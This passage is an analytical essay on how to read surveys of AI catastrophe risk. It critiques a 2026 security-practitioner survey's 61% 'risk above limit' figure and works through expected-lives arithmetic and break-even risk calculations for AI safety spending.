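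The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported that 61% "felt" the probability of catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership. That sounds as if respondents made the comparison themselves. In fact Tkeshelashvili and colleagues made it for them, by lining up each person's answers to the two questions. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

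| Estimated risk | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than the limit | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The 61% is the top two rows together, or 34 people.

Both answers come from one person, so the comparison between them remains valid even if that person distorts them, as long as both are distorted in the same way. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a credence of 4% and a limit of 1%. Ann answers literally, while Bob reports square roots and so answers 20% and 10%. Comparing Ann's answers with Bob's would wrongly suggest that Bob is more worried and also more tolerant of risk. But both have a credence above their own limit, and their answers correctly show this. The 61% is therefore more robust than any median in the earlier surveys.

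The 61% figure covers only people who answered both the risk and limit questions. On the limit question, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a figure. If all 55 people missing from the table had a risk and a limit in mind, the share of the whole sample at or above their limit could be anywhere from 31% to 80%. The summary page for the Institute for Security and Technology's report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, correctly attributes the 61% to "those who answered both questions", but the press release leaves this out. The institute also recruited respondents through professional networks, so the figure can't be generalized to the profession.

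### Ties, formats and different catastrophes

The 61% includes everyone who chose the same range for their credence and their limit. Someone with a credence of 1% and a limit of 4% would choose "1% to under 5%" both times and count as "at or above", although their credence is only a quarter of their limit. The share whose credence really is at or above their limit is therefore between 45% and 61%. It is a majority only if at least four of the nine people who chose the same range twice have a credence at or above their limit.

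Excluding ties, 25 people put the risk above their limit and 22 put it below. If practitioners were evenly divided, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. The title of one chart in the report states that most experts put the risk above their threshold, but only 45% did.

The meaning of a tie also depends on how the limit question was worded. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the chosen range in one place as the maximum that society should accept, and in another as the level at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. The nine tied people find the risk tolerable if the first description is right, but not if the second is.

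People plausibly distort both answers in the same way when both questions offer ranges of percentages. The assumption would fail badly if one question used percentages and the other used "1 in X". The XPT graduates' median for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million with that change of format, so if a survey asked for the risk in percentages and the limit as "1 in X", nearly everyone might appear to be over their limit. Even with matching formats, a respondent might base the limit on aviation safety, where tiny probabilities are normal, and the risk on a general feeling of unease.

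The two answers must also concern the same catastrophe. A respondent could estimate the risk of 10 million deaths but set the limit with extinction in mind, which would make the limit too low for the comparison. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises the launch event, where Tkeshelashvili described the result as being about humans losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe. But the risk question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, and respondents' most common worry was deliberate misuse by adversaries, which doesn't require anyone to lose control.

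The press release also misstated the result of a separate question about loss of control. It reported that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In the report, 33% is the median *probability* that respondents gave, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The first LEAP report made the reverse mistake, presenting a predicted share of people as a probability.

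Even a perfect count of the people who are over their limit can't show how far over they are. If someone answers 10% for the risk and 5% for their limit, the first answer is twice the second. But if those answers are the square roots of the probabilities the person actually holds, the risk is four times the limit (1% against 0.25%).

Knowing that a person's risk estimate exceeds their own limit doesn't show what they want done. Someone with a limit of 5% might put the risk at 10% if the United States leads in AI and 15% if a rival does. Both estimates exceed the limit, but this person would still prefer American leadership because the risk is lower. Across the whole sample, 29% of respondents leaned towards speed in AI development, 32% leaned towards safety, and most of the rest chose a balance.

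A direct question would avoid several of these problems. The institute could describe one catastrophe and ask respondents whether its probability is above, below or about equal to the highest they would accept, with an option for people who have no limit.

### Multiplying a probability by lives

A limit can also come from an economic model. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what maximum probability of doom a benevolent social planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. This limit doesn't share any respondent's distortion, so the argument for comparing respondents' probabilities with their own limits no longer applies. Comparing a surveyed 5% with the planner's limit requires either taking the 5% literally or showing that the distortion is too small to matter.

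Expected deaths raise the same difficulty. In October 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded. The institute plans to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for putting numbers on AI risks (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). While setting out Tsimerman's case, Gowers argues that if mathematicians can reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the work is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

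The calculation is 0.001 × 8.3 billion people = 8.3 million. This is correct only if "0.1%" means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, the same work saves 415,000 expected lives when the risk is 5%, and about 32,000 when the risk is the superforecasters' median for 2100, 0.38%.

The argument is valid if read in percentage points, and it doesn't depend on any survey. Its "if" clause requires the difference between two small probabilities to have a definite size on a scale where certainty is 1, so knowing which probability is larger isn't enough. The work must reduce the chance of extinction by as much as the chance of drawing one named ticket out of 1,000. This can make sense even for a person with no exact credence. Someone whose credence ranges from 1% to 20% might agree that a safeguard removes a one-in-a-thousand route to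 disaster, which would lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points throughout that range.

Survey answers are a problem here because they may not equal the respondents' credences. Suppose a respondent's answer falls by 0.1 points after hearing about the mathematicians' work. The table shows how many expected lives that fall represents if the credence is equal to the answer, half of it, its square or its square root.

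| Credence behind the answer | Answer falls from 5% to 4.9% | Answer falls from 0.38% to 0.28% |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 8.3 million | 8.3 million |
| Half the answer | 4.2 million | 4.2 million |
| Its square | 820,000 | 55,000 |
| Its square root | 19 million | 72 million |

Halving every credence halves the result wherever the answer started. With the square or the square root, the number of lives saved by a 0.1-point fall also depends on where the answer started. In practice, a change from 5% to 4.9% would rarely appear in a survey, because most people round.

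*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* multiplies whole risks instead of differences. It converts the superforecasters' 0.38% into 39.3 million expected deaths from extinction by AI by 2100. It then values cutting that risk by 1% (explicitly not one percentage point) at $10.5 billion to the US government, assuming $7 million per American life and a 3% annual discount rate. If the superforecasters' credence is half their answer, the value is $5.25 billion. If it is the square of their answer, the expected deaths fall to about 150,000 and the value to $40 million.

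The number of deaths needs as much care as the probability. For catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, the same calculation uses a death toll of exactly 10% and gives 22 million expected deaths from AI. That figure can only be a lower bound, because it is smaller than the figure for extinction alone, and nearly every extinction would also be a catastrophe. Multiplying the AI researchers' 5% median by the world's population wouldn't give expected deaths, because their question included permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

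### Finding the break-even risk

Economists reasonably reply that decisions need numbers of some kind. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, acknowledges huge uncertainty about the quantities involved but warns against abandoning important problems for lack of data. A government that spends nothing has also made a decision, which it can justify only by treating the risk as too small, or the remedies as too weak, to be worth the money.

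But a decision may need only a rough number. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base a cost-benefit case on published estimates, and note that these needn't be perfectly accurate because it is often enough that the risks exceed some low value. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a 17% risk of global catastrophe. If Ord's figure for AI were ten times too high, the total would still be about 9%. The case for a policy that reduces all three risks therefore depends less on the accuracy of the AI estimate than the case for a policy aimed at AI alone.

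To see how much distortion a conclusion can withstand, we can work out the *break-even risk*, the probability at which a measure's benefits equal its costs. Suppose a safety programme costs $850 per American, about 1% of a year's GDP per head, and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by AI before 2050. Count only American lives, at $10 million each, and leave out discounting and future generations. If the risk is p, the programme breaks even when

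p × 1/10 × $10,000,000 = $850,

which gives p = 0.085%, or about 1 in 1,200. The table compares this with the XPT's medians for extinction by AI by 2050.

| Credence behind the answer | Median expert | Worth it? | Median superforecaster | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 1.1% | yes | 0.03% | no |
| Half the answer | 0.55% | yes | 0.015% | no |
| Its square | 0.012% | no | 0.000009% | no |
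| Its square root | 10.5% | yes | 1.7% | yes |

The median expert's answer supports the programme even if it is twelve times the expert's actual credence. The superforecaster's answer counts against the programme unless the superforecaster's actual credence is about three times higher. Someone who thinks both groups' answers are right to within a factor of two can therefore draw a firm conclusion from each. The two conclusions conflict, so the reader still has to decide which group to believe.

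The assumption about effectiveness matters as much as the probability. If the programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 0.85%. The expert's answer would still exceed it, but a probability half as large would not.

Survey organisers could also present the break-even risk as a lottery, asking each person whether extinction by AI before 2050 is more or less likely than drawing one named ticket at random from 1,200. They could then count the people who answer "more likely", whose credences would justify the programme on these assumptions.
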